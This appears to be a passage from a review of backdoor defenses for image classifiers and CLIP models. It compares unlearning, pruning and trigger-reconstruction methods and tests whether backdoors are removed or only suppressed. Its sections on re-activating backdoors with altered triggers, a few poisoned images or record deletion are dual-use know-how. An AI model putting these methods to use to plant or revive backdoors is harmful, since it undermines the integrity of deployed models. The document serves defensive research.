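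| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.76 / 99.94 | 74.76 / 99.80 | 74.83 / 99.97 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 69.65 / 58.04 | 69.26 / 14.28 | 70.73 / 37.74 | 71.16 / 93.31 |
| RoCLIP | 72.14 / 97.56 | 71.17 / 76.69 | 73.89 / 88.80 | 73.60 / 99.28 |
| CleanCLIP | 68.99 / 1.38 | 69.29 / 0.27 | 70.63 / 0.07 | 70.56 / 73.63 |
| Gradient ascent, real trigger | 74.08 / 0.00 | 73.42 / 0.00 | 73.17 / 0.02 | 73.20 / 0.02 |
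| TBAR, real trigger | 74.16 / 0.14 | 74.25 / 0.19 | 74.08 / 0.19 | 72.67 / 0.14 |
| Gradient ascent, reconstructed | 74.38 / 49.32 | 74.75 / 99.93 | 74.12 / 0.00 | – |
| TBAR, reconstructed | 74.26 / 15.28 | 73.68 / 1.20 | 74.42 / 0.00 | – |

Gradient ascent does as well as TBAR when the defender has the real trigger and stops training at the right time. This is surprising because deletion algorithms did poorly in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. One or two passes over the triggered images matched TBAR on the smaller CLIP model, but further training often caused sharp drops in clean accuracy. This is the closest evidence here on how gradient ascent affects a large model's general ability, though it comes from triggered images rather than clean ones.

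TBAR's advantage is clearer with reconstructed triggers. On the smaller model, it reduced ASR to below 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, compared with 8.30%, 76.40% and 35.67% for gradient ascent. It lost more accuracy than gradient ascent on all three, though the difference on BadNets was only 0.12 points. The Blended model's accuracy fell from 61.39% to 55.56%. CleanCLIP is still worth considering for a defender with plenty of clean data. On the larger model, it removed the BadNets backdoor more thoroughly than TBAR with a reconstructed trigger, but lost almost six points of accuracy.

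The vectors can also transfer between models. Abdelraheem and colleagues computed a vector on an ImageNet model with a BadNets backdoor and applied it to a model trained on a different dataset. The second model's ASR fell from 91.20% to 0.99%, even though the two models had different target labels. Transfer reduced clean accuracy more for Blended, from 74.81% to 62.91% on that dataset.

TBAR is poison unlearning in both settings, because the weight change comes from triggered images with the target label. A defender without the real trigger needs only the model and clean images, much as in clean unlearning, but the repair depends on reconstructing the trigger well. DECREE fails to detect BadCLIP, so TBAR has no weight change to subtract. The clean-data defenses also perform worst against BadCLIP.

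For SIG, whose trigger is a faint wave pattern, DECREE found a pattern that made the smaller CLIP model predict "television", although the attacker's target was "banana". The original CLIP model, which had no backdoor, also predicted "television". Abdelraheem and colleagues identified the real target only by checking which class's score had changed most between the two models. A defender who downloads a backdoored model may not have a clean original to compare it with. Even with the correct target, the ASR was 5.43% after TBAR and 3.01% after gradient ascent, which also had slightly better clean accuracy.

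## Do the methods find the backdoor neurons?

The defenses described so far use clean unlearning to decide what to cut or reset, but they make opposite assumptions about how it affects backdoor neurons. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) and *Expose Before You Defend* assume it leaves these neurons almost unchanged. Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD) and Unlearn and Relearn (ULRL) look for the neurons it changes most. Both pairs report low attack success rates (ASRs), so we can't tell from a low ASR which assumption is right.

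### Two opposite explanations

In the 2023 paper on RNP, Li and colleagues argue that because every defense image is clean, gradient ascent should mainly damage the neurons that handle clean features and leave the backdoor neurons "largely preserved". They conclude in an appendix that a defender who skips the recovery step should prune the neurons that changed least. With recovery, they say, the defender should instead prune the neurons that change most, because recovery repurposes the backdoor neurons. This second rule is about changes during recovery, whereas TSBD ranks neurons by how much they change during unlearning.

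The evidence for "largely preserved" is weak. When Li and colleagues pruned without recovery, the ASR fell below 8% on all five attacks, but clean accuracy collapsed, to 11.82% in the worst case. A classifier this badly damaged may stop responding to the trigger no matter which neurons the defender removes. They also show feature maps for one triggered image, in which the trigger's corner stays bright after unlearning while the rest fades. The response to the trigger clearly survived, but it could have survived even if the weights behind it had changed a lot.

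Lin and colleagues explain the opposite view by measuring activations. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, they took the average activation on clean images and on triggered ones, before and after unlearning. If $\Delta h_c$ and $\Delta h_p$ are the changes on clean and triggered images, they propose that Neuron Weight Change (NWC) roughly follows

$$\text{NWC}\propto|\Delta h_c|+|\Delta h_p|.$$

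Clean unlearning raised the activations on triggered images and poison unlearning lowered them, while activations on clean images changed only slightly in both cases. The largest activation was 1.71 in the backdoored model and 0.57 in a clean one. Lin and colleagues infer that neurons that respond strongly to the trigger are the easiest to modify, so both kinds of unlearning change them most.

*Removing Backdoors from Neural Networks by Unlearning on Clean Data* suggests that the rise in activation on triggered images suppresses the clean activations and so lowers clean accuracy. This is hard to follow, because an image without the trigger never produces that higher activation. The rise is more likely a side effect of weight changes that alter the response to clean images a little and the response to triggered images a lot. The ascent also changes earlier layers, so a neuron's activation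 can rise even if its own weights don't change.

In support of ULRL, Min and colleagues argue that changing the backdoor neurons raises the loss whether or not an image's true class is the target. If it isn't, ascent can make the model more wrong by strengthening these neurons' push toward the target. If it is, ascent can make the same neurons push away from the target, so that the absence of the trigger counts as evidence for another class.

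Their Blended example fits the second case. After two epochs of unlearning, test accuracy was 4.18%, below the 10% the model would have scored by calling every image an airplane, the target class. The model must also have misclassified more than half of the real airplanes. The problem with the argument is that gradient ascent can change a weight only if the weight multiplies something other than zero on the clean images, however useful the change would be.

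### A toy model of the disagreement

A model with two neurons and invented numbers illustrates this point. For an input outside the target class, let the margin in favor of the true class be

$$m=w_c a_c-w_b a_b,$$

where $a_c$ and $a_b$ are the activations of a clean neuron and a backdoor neuron, and $w_c$ and $w_b$ are the weights on them. The model is right when $m$ is positive and predicts the target label when it is negative. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, one step of gradient ascent changes the weights by

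$$\Delta w_c=-\eta\,s\,a_c,\qquad \Delta w_b=+\eta\,s\,a_b,\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Each weight moves in proportion to its neuron's activation on the clean input. In this example, the weights start at $w_c=4$ and $w_b=6$, $a_c=1$, and the trigger raises $a_b$ to 1. The table shows what happens if the ascent continues until $w_c$ reaches 0.

| $a_b$ on clean input | Final $w_b$ | Clean margin, start → end | Triggered margin, start → end |
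|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 → 0 | −2 → −6 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 → −0.64 | −2 → −6.4 |

If the backdoor neuron is inactive on clean inputs, unlearning doesn't change its weight, as in the first explanation. If it is slightly active, its weight increases, as in the second, and the damaged model assigns clean inputs to the target class. The backdoor survives in both cases, and its margin grows because the clean neuron no longer counteracts it.

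Ranking neurons by weight change therefore cannot identify a dormant backdoor neuron. The neuron must be at least somewhat active on clean data, and even then the ranking may miss it. With $a_b=0.1$, the backdoor weight changes by 0.4 and the clean weight by 4, so a defender who zeroed the weight that changed most would remove the clean one.

Two features of real networks make the methods more likely to find backdoor neurons. First, a backdoor neuron can be active on images of many classes. Suppose nine non-target classes each have their own clean neuron but share one backdoor neuron. All nine classes then push on the backdoor neuron's weight, as they do on the target's neuron in ULRL. That weight changes most once $a_b$ exceeds about 0.11, instead of 1. Images of the target class would slightly offset these pushes.

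The second is that NWC adds up changes in a neuron's incoming weights, whereas $w_b$ is an outgoing weight. In a ReLU network, the gradient for an incoming weight depends on the neuron's outgoing weight and on whether the neuron is active, but not on how strongly it fires. At the start of the ascent, the gradients for the backdoor neuron's incoming weights would be 1.5 times those for the clean neuron's (6 against 4) if both received the same inputs. The backdoor neuron could then rank near the top even if it were only faintly active.

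This also suggests that the weight changes in clean and poison unlearning may be correlated because the weights of neurons with large outgoing weights change most, whatever the model is unlearning. A useful control would be to unlearn images carrying a pattern that the model has never associated with any class, and see whether the weight changes correlate just as well. Lin and colleagues don't include this control.

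### Checking the rankings against the real trigger

Researchers who have the trigger can check a ranking directly. The usual yardstick is Trigger-Activated Change (TAC), which comes from a 2022 pruning method called Channel Lipschitzness Pruning. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, with activation $f_{l,i}$ and trigger $\delta$, it is the average difference

$$\text{TAC}_{l,i}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f_{l,i}(x+\delta)-f_{l,i}(x)\big].$$

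TAC measures how strongly a neuron reacts to the trigger. A neuron whose activation averages 0.2 on clean images and 1.5 on the same images with the trigger has a TAC of 1.3. Papers treat TAC as the ground truth for which neurons are backdoor neurons, but a neuron can react to a trigger such as a white square without affecting the prediction.

Lin and colleagues selected equal numbers of top neurons by TAC and by NWC and counted how many appeared in both groups. They also compared TAC with the rankings used by fine-pruning, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and RNP. NWC had the largest overlap with TAC at every selection size. The comparison is most informative for small selections, because two random selections of 10% of the neurons share about 10% of their members, while two of 90% share about 90%.

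In November 2025, Kazuki Iwahana and four coauthors reached a less favorable conclusion in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, writing that clean unlearning still has limited success at identifying neurons with high TAC. They measured the overlap in the features just before the final layer. RNP was the most consistent of the existing methods, which conflicts with Lin and colleagues' ordering of the methods. RNP's ranking matched TAC well for small selections on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, but poorly on Tiny ImageNet. Both teams found that their own measure matched TAC best, so an independent comparison would be useful.

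### Reconstructing the effect of the trigger

The 2025 team proposed estimating TAC without any triggered images. A successful trigger shifts an image's features far enough for the target class to win, and they assume that it shifts them little further than that. So for each class $k$, they look for the smallest single shift $s_k$ that moves every clean image into that class. With $\hat x_i$ for the features of image $i$ and $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for class $k$, and leaving out the layer's constants, the problem is

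$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(w_k-w_j)\cdot(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k.$$

The 2,500 images and nine rival classes give 22,500 conditions, which reduce to nine because only the image that is hardest to move matters for each rival class. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best answer, while a search over pixels, as in Neural Cleanse, is not guaranteed to find it.

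The target class should need an unusually short shift. On CIFAR-10, its shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average over all classes (the maximum possible with ten classes is 3). The shortest shift in a clean model was only 1.48 standard deviations below average. The team also tried each of the ten classes as the target, which the main tests of RNP and TSBD don't do. The target generally still stood out.

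To remove the backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the model to classify clean images correctly with and without the shift added to their features. This is poison unlearning, except that the defender reconstructs the trigger inside the network instead of in the image. The team compared this method with existing defenses on six attacks, using 5% of the training data. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success rate (ASR), in percent. FT-SAM and SAU don't identify individual neurons.

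| Defense | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73 / 99.71 | 94.23 / 98.95 |
| RNP | 93.56 / 62.65 | 87.60 / 14.45 |
| TSBD | 79.76 / 47.38 | 93.18 / 74.99 |
| FT-SAM | 92.86 / 2.02 | 94.57 / 34.09 |
| SAU | 89.96 / 1.14 | 92.85 / 0.09 |
| Pruning by reconstructed TAC | 90.69 / 46.02 | 93.91 / 34.95 |
| Fine-tuning with reconstructed TAC | 92.24 / 2.43 | 93.94 / 2.39 |

The TSBD figures aren't a fair test of the method. The team couldn't get TSBD's penalized fine-tuning to work without a large loss of accuracy, so they used ordinary fine-tuning instead. One of the six CIFAR-10 models ended up with 29.22% clean accuracy and an ASR of 91.38%, which looks more like a failed run than a weak defense. On three of the other five, TSBD left an ASR below 9%.

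The team reports that its own measure, reconstructed TAC, ranks neurons better than any earlier method, yet pruning the top 20% still left an ASR of 46.02% on CIFAR-10. Using the same information to guide fine-tuning worked far better. FT-SAM did slightly better still on CIFAR-10 without looking for backdoor neurons. Identifying the target class also mattered less than one might expect. When the team used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 4.73%, and accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

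A better match with TAC doesn't reliably mean better backdoor removal for RNP either. Its ranking matched TAC well on CIFAR-10, where it left an attack success rate of 62.65%, and poorly on Tiny ImageNet, where it left 11.24%. This may be because RNP pruned more on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 8.39 points, compared with 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

### Four results for the same method

Four teams have reported average results for RNP on CIFAR-10, and they differ enormously:

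| Team | Network | Clean images | Attacks | ASR left (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 500 | 12 | 5.03 | 1.36 |
| Min and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 500 | 12 | 6.60 | 9.61 |
| Lin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 250 | 8 | 29.28 | 2.35 |
| The 2025 team | ResNet-18 | 2,500 | 6 | 62.65 | 0.17 |

A few attacks account for most of the average ASR. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, three-quarters of the total ASR comes from Blended and from SIG, on which RNP had no effect. In the tests by Min and colleagues, nearly all of the remaining ASR comes from the Blind attack, which still succeeded 73.77% of the time, while the other eleven attacks averaged about 0.5%.

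The middle two rows can be compared more closely, because both teams probably used the same models for the eight attacks they share. On those eight, Min and colleagues report an average ASR of 0.46% and an average loss of 12.16 points. They seem to have pruned heavily, and Lin and colleagues cautiously. The results may also differ because Lin and colleagues adapted RNP to BackdoorBench, while Min and colleagues kept the original implementation.

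The pruning threshold alone could produce differences of this size. In a BadNets test by Li and colleagues, a threshold of 0.65 removed 23 neurons and left an ASR of 81%. Raising it to 0.7 removed another 18 neurons and reduced the ASR to almost zero. Li and colleagues normally adjusted the threshold for each model until accuracy had fallen by about two points. The 2025 team used 0.7 for every CIFAR-10 model, which barely reduced accuracy and left four of the six backdoors with an ASR above 87%. The 2025 team also used more clean images, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because more data usually lowered the ASR in the original tests and made RNP remove too much.

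Threshold choice can't fully explain the poor results, though. If the mask ranked backdoor neurons clearly ahead of clean ones, some threshold would remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues found such thresholds on their own models. On the Blended model that the other two teams apparently shared, one run lost 4.71 points of accuracy and still had an ASR of 79.74%, while the other reached an ASR of zero but lost 23.06 points. The two runs used different amounts of data, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many clean neurons ranked above the backdoor neurons that mattered.

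### There may be no separate set to find

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a backdoor does not live in one identifiable group of neurons, although all of these comparisons assume that it does. They applied RNP to one part of a BadNets model at a time. Removing 56 neurons from the first of the network's four blocks lowered the ASR from 100% to 9.98%, and removing 55 from the last block lowered it to 6.50%. These are different neurons, so the backdoor looks more like a path through the whole network that a defender can cut in several places. Accuracy on clean images fell to 73.37% after pruning in the first block but stayed at 93.61% after pruning in the last.

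Backdoor neurons also seem to overlap more with clean neurons when the attacker poisons fewer images. Against BadNets, RNP kept the ASR below 6% at every poisoning rate in the 2023 paper, but clean accuracy after pruning fell from 92.22% with 5,000 poisoned images to 84.8% with 500 and 56.32% with 250. Li and colleagues suspect that poisoning fewer images leaves the backdoor neurons better hidden among the clean ones.

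Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels, may produce even more sharing. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted such backdoors in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The inputs were event-based data, which record when each pixel gets brighter or darker. The trigger changed only the timing of these events, and they added it only to training examples already in the target class.

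Riaño and colleagues then tried the pruning half of fine-pruning on six combinations of dataset and network. They ranked the neurons in the layer before the classifier by how often they fired on 2,000 clean examples, removed the least active first, and stopped once accuracy had dropped by four points. The attack success rate didn't change in three cases. In the other three it fell by 12 to 28 percentage points, with large differences between runs. They conclude that the network learned the trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean examples, so there were no dormant backdoor neurons to remove.

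They inferred this sharing from the failure of pruning and didn't measure it neuron by neuron, but another of their tests makes it more plausible. On a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, a detector that reads the same layer found all the poisoned training examples at a false alarm rate of 1%, yet pruning that layer had no effect on the ASR. The trigger evidently left a distinct pattern of activity there that didn't depend on the quietest neurons.

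The link to clean labels is weaker. They argue that the poison never changes the weights directly, but this is equally true of BadNets and Blended. Fine-pruning also left a Blended backdoor almost intact in tests by Lin and colleagues, even though Blended changes the labels. The 2023 paper by Li and colleagues offers a better comparison, with two attacks that use a similar grid pattern. RNP needed to remove only 41 neurons for BadNets. For the label-consistent attack, which also adds noise to the images, it removed 103 and still left an ASR of 8.87%.

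Riaño and colleagues didn't test clean unlearning. In the toy model, a backdoor neuron that is also active on clean data changes a lot during the ascent, so NWC would probably flag it. But NWC would also flag many ordinary neurons, and zeroing the neurons that both tasks share would damage both. RNP would tend to miss shared filters, because its recovery step favors keeping any filter that helps with clean images at full strength. Clean labels alone don't defeat either method, though. TSBD left an ASR of only 1.27% on SIG, another clean-label attack, and RNP left 0.43% in the original tests.

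## Is the backdoor removed or only suppressed?

When the clean task and the backdoor share neurons, a defense may stop the trigger from changing the model's predictions without erasing what the network learned about the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) would be low whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed. Researchers have used four kinds of test to distinguish these outcomes, and each requires comparison with a model that was never poisoned.

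| Test | Result if the backdoor is gone |
|---|---|
| Add the original trigger to test images | The ASR is as low as in a never-poisoned model |
| Look for other inputs that shift the network's features in the same direction as the trigger | They are no easier to find than in a never-poisoned model |
| Retrain the model briefly on a few triggered images | The ASR rises no faster than in a never-poisoned model |
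| Measure the network's internal response to the trigger | It resembles the backdoored model's response no more than a never-poisoned model's does |

A low ASR shows only that the model passes the test in the top row, because ASR depends only on which class gets the highest score. Suppose an image scores 4 for its true class and −1 for the target class, and the trigger raises the target's score to 9. A defense that removes just over half of the trigger's effect lowers that score to just under 4, so the model classifies the image correctly. The image then affects the ASR exactly as if the defense had removed the trigger's effect completely, even though the trigger still adds almost five points to the target's score.

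All four tests require the real trigger, so they are useful for evaluating a defense in research but not for checking a downloaded model.

### Re-activating a backdoor with an altered trigger

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) tested whether a slightly altered trigger would work on repaired models. It applied six defenses, none of which uses clean unlearning, to CIFAR-10 models backdoored by seven attacks. The defenses were Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, FT-SAM, SAU, Feature Shift Tuning (FST) and NAD, which fine-tunes a model to match the internal activity of a cleaner "teacher" model.

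Each repaired model was tested by searching for a single change to the trigger that would re-activate the backdoor, with each pixel altered by at most 5% of its range. One version of the search had access to the model's weights, while the other had only the scores the model returned for submitted images. The figures are average attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

| Defense | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
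|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Never-poisoned model | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The bottom row matters most for interpreting these results because small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any ordinary image classifier, so a high success rate doesn't by itself show that a backdoor has survived. When the search had access to the weights, it succeeded 93.92% of the time on the repaired models and 85.00% on the never-poisoned ones. With queries only, the rates were 59.93% and 56.98%. Most of this smaller gap comes from Neural Cleanse, which had left four of the seven backdoors fully working. Without Neural Cleanse, the repaired models average 57.6%, less than a point above the never-poisoned ones.

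Other settings give better evidence that some of the backdoor survived. On Tiny ImageNet, the search with known weights succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired models and 39.76% on never-poisoned ones. The gap was about 16 points for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and 14 for traffic signs. The gap in the main CIFAR-10 test may be small partly because rates near 90% leave little room for a difference. A tighter limit on the changes might better distinguish repaired models from never-poisoned ones.

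Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP models. In models defended with CleanCLIP, re-activation raised the average ASR from 26.84% to 80.46%. They report no baseline for CLIP models that were never poisoned, so it isn't clear how much of this rise comes from the backdoor.

### Measuring the internal response

To measure what remains inside a repaired model, Zhu and colleagues defined the Backdoor Existence Coefficient (BEC). They pick out the neurons in the backdoored model that react most to the trigger, using Trigger-Activated Change, and record the same neurons' activations on triggered images in three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a never-poisoned one. Let $S_D^{(l)}$ be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models in layer $l$, and $S_C^{(l)}$ the similarity between the never-poisoned and backdoored models. Identical activations have a similarity of 1. Over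 $N$ layers, the coefficient is

$$\text{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_D^{(l)}-S_C^{(l)}}{1-S_C^{(l)}}.$$

A backdoored model scores 1 and the never-poisoned model scores 0. If the similarities in one layer are 0.8 and 0.3, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

Many repaired models had a high BEC despite an ASR near zero. BEC was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU and notably high for FST. For most attacks, repaired models with a higher BEC were also easier to re-activate, which suggests that it measures something relevant to the backdoor.

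This comparison may exaggerate how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so each of its neurons usually still does roughly the same job, while the neuron in the same position in a separately trained model may do something unrelated. A repaired model could therefore resemble the backdoored one more closely for reasons that have nothing to do with the trigger. A model repaired with the real trigger would be a useful additional control.

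### Retraining on a handful of triggered images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) included that control in a different test. They retrained repaired CIFAR-10 models for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the target label. They tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger. Again, none of these defenses uses clean unlearning. Four of the five researchers had developed FST.

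The table gives the ASR, in percent, before and then after retraining. The models are ResNet-18 networks, and the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. Path-Aware Minimization is the team's proposed improvement.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 8.12 | 0.61 / 1.26 | 0.81 / 1.33 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.94 / 1.08 | 3.37 / 4.93 | 0.53 / 2.47 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
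| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 4.24 / 100 | 0.30 / 54.93 | 0.44 / 82.74 | 0.92 / 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 / 100 | 5.77 / 100 | 1.63 / 93.99 | 2.49 / 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 / 100 | 2.01 / 78.93 | 4.80 / 72.20 | 3.14 / 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 / 100 | 0.81 / 99.87 | 0.63 / 85.53 | 0.41 / 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 / 100 | 0.00 / 99.80 | 2.46 / 68.57 | 2.64 / 99.97 |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 1.14 / 3.90 | 1.67 / 2.69 | 1.24 / 3.31 | 4.92 / 8.31 |

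After any of the five existing defenses, models in most cases relearn the backdoor almost completely from so few examples that a never-poisoned model hardly learns it. This is much stronger evidence of suppression than the results with altered triggers. The Blended backdoor came back after retraining with a single triggered image.

The backdoor returned less strongly in some settings. On the larger ResNet-50, the attack success rate for BadNets after I-BAU rose only to 17.94%, compared with 4.10% for the never-poisoned model.

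The models repaired with the real trigger also started from backdoored weights, yet retraining barely raised their ASR. A low ASR can therefore last, but the repair may not have erased the backdoor. The repair trained the models on many triggered images with their correct labels, which may have made them ignore the trigger so strongly that a few contrary examples couldn't reverse the effect.

### How close the repaired model stays to the backdoored one

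To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model, $W_1$, with those of the backdoored model, $W_0$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

They then measured the ASR as $t$ fell from 1 to 0. With the existing defenses, the ASR tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the real-trigger repair, it stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the existing defenses leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model, so a little retraining can move them back.

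Path-Aware Minimization is meant to move repaired models further from the backdoored model. At each update, the defender takes a temporary step toward the backdoored model, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the repaired model. The training data include triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, so this method is poison unlearning. On the models in the table, it lowered average clean accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68%.

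Min and colleagues set the temporary step according to the attack, using 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack, and 0.5 for Blended and SSBA. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this, and the step size affects the result. For Blended, the ASR after retraining was 33.29% with a step of 0.1, compared with 2.69% with a step of 0.5.

They also looked for changes to triggered images that would imitate the effect of retraining without altering the model. The first changes they found also fooled models that had never been poisoned, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on the model repaired with the real trigger. The resulting changes raised the ASR of repaired models by 66.13 points on average but had little effect on never-poisoned ones. The penalty was designed to produce this contrast, but the result still shows that some inputs can fool repaired models without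 fooling classifiers in general.

### When does suppression matter in practice?

People often fine-tune downloaded models, so an attacker may be able to slip a few triggered examples into the fine-tuning data. The same attacker could also plant a new backdoor in a clean model. Min and colleagues used only five triggered images for BadNets because ten would have significantly raised the ASR of the never-poisoned model. In this setting, even if a defense removed the backdoor completely, the attacker would need only a few more images. The retraining test is therefore more useful for detecting what a defense left behind than for estimating the practical danger.

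Deleting data can also activate a dormant backdoor. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* describes an attack that works by deleting selected clean records. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) activated a backdoor by deleting specially crafted but correctly labeled records.

### Other inputs that use the same direction

A defense may teach a model to ignore one trigger while leaving it open to others that have the same internal effect. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimated this effect from the average features of the same images with and without the trigger:

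$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

On a BadNets model, they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction without changing the images. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% of the way, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

They then searched for "alternative triggers", which are small changes to an image that produce the target label and move the image's features along $d$. They tested these after the fine-tuning step of BAN, after NAD, and after fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels. None of these defenses is a clean unlearning method.

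These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 for the original trigger, then for the alternative ones, in percent:

| Attack | After BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 / 80.88 | 8.92 / 63.38 |
| Blended | 9.44 / 87.48 | 7.86 / 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 / 81.96 | 10.37 / 68.06 |
| Input-aware | 21.13 / 74.22 | 10.43 / 85.02 |

The original triggers mostly worked no better than on never-poisoned models, where they succeeded about 10% of the time. Alternative triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time only in the experiments that unlearn triggers by fine-tuning. Neither BAN nor NAD left a rate that high, although Abad and colleagues state in their introduction that alternative triggers still reach it after defenses.

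In one of these, they fine-tuned the model on alternative triggers with correct labels, then searched for new triggers. On CIFAR-10, the new triggers succeeded 97.24% of the time for BadNets, 95.13% for Blended and 99.04% for WaNet, with changes of at most about 3% of the pixel range. Before any unlearning, a standard search for changes of the same size, without using $d$, had succeeded at almost the same rates: 98.18%, 96.99% and 99.07%.

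This may show that the backdoor survived, but the ordinary weakness of image classifiers to small changes could also explain it. Abad and colleagues tested never-poisoned models only with the original triggers, so there is no baseline for the alternative triggers. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same change to every image, their never-poisoned CIFAR-10 models gave the target label 85.00% of the time. Abad and colleagues tailored each change to one image, which should make it easier to produce the target label. The size limits and networks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a success rate of 63% to 87% after a defense might be no higher than a clean model's.

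They answer this objection by arguing that alternative triggers follow the backdoor's direction $d$, whereas an ordinary adversarial change might reach the target class along a different direction. The guided search did produce features that aligned more closely with $d$ than those from the standard search. This would answer the objection only if $d$ were specific to the backdoor.

### Suppressing a feature without changing the decision

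*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) found that the main direction $d$ in which a trigger moves the features is almost parallel to the last layer's weights for the target class, with a cosine similarity between 0.93 and 0.97 for four attacks on CIFAR-10. If the target class is airplane, an ordinary change that makes a cat look like an airplane to the network would probably move the features in much the same direction. Alignment with $d$ is therefore weak evidence that an input uses the backdoor.

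It also makes the backdoor difficult to remove by erasing a direction. Yu gave the defender pairs of clean and triggered images, used them to find the trigger's directions, and removed those directions from the features just before the last layer. Even with the best settings for each attack, the ASR was 13.9% for BadNets, 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blended and 94.1% for SIG.

The reason is that removing a feature changes the prediction only if it changes the scores by enough. Let $m$ be the target's lead over the highest-scoring other class on a triggered image. If the edit lowers the target's score by $\delta_t$ and raises the highest score among the other classes by $\delta_o$, the model stops predicting the target when

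$$m-(\delta_t+\delta_o)<0.$$

Suppose the target class scores 8 and the next class 3, so $m=5$. An edit that lowers the target to 5 and raises the other class to 4 cuts the lead from 5 to 1, so the target still wins. Across 12 models, the average value of the left-hand side had a correlation of −0.98 with how often the edit changed the prediction.

LEACE, an existing method for erasing a concept from a network's features, was even less effective. It left an average ASR of 99.2%, although Yu gave it the same kind of paired images.

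Yu's own method, InstantForget, changes the decision without removing anything from the model. It learns what clean features normally look like, flags inputs whose features are unusually far from that norm, and replaces those features with the average for clean images outside the target class. This lowered the average ASR from 99.5% to 7.1%, though WaNet still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2% overall and from 96.9% to 84.7% on the target class.

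InstantForget lowers the ASR without removing the backdoor. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the backdoor returns in full as soon as someone switches the filter off. It also fails against an attacker who trains the model to keep triggered features close to clean ones. Against this attack, the filter still flagged 96.9% of triggered inputs on average, but replacing their features no longer changed the prediction, and the ASR was 99.6%.

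Yu couldn't get Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) and several other defenses to work in the test setup and dropped them, so the evaluation doesn't cover clean unlearning.

### Do pruning, zeroing and resetting leave less behind?

There is a reasonable argument that resetting weights removes a backdoor more durably than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning may move a weight only slightly, so a little retraining can move it back. Setting a weight to zero or a random number erases the information it held, so the network would have to learn it again.

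But a defense can lower the ASR by breaking the backdoor's path through the network in only one place. If a defender resets the last layer, the earlier layers may still turn the trigger into distinctive features, and retraining only has to reconnect those features to the target label. If the defender prunes an early layer, the later connections to the target may remain. Either way, relearning the backdoor would be easier than learning it from scratch.

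The results for FST fit this explanation. FST resets the whole last layer, yet its BEC was notably high in Zhu and colleagues' tests. In Min and colleagues' retraining test, its average ASR returned to 93.9%, compared with 87.3% for FT-SAM, which resets nothing.

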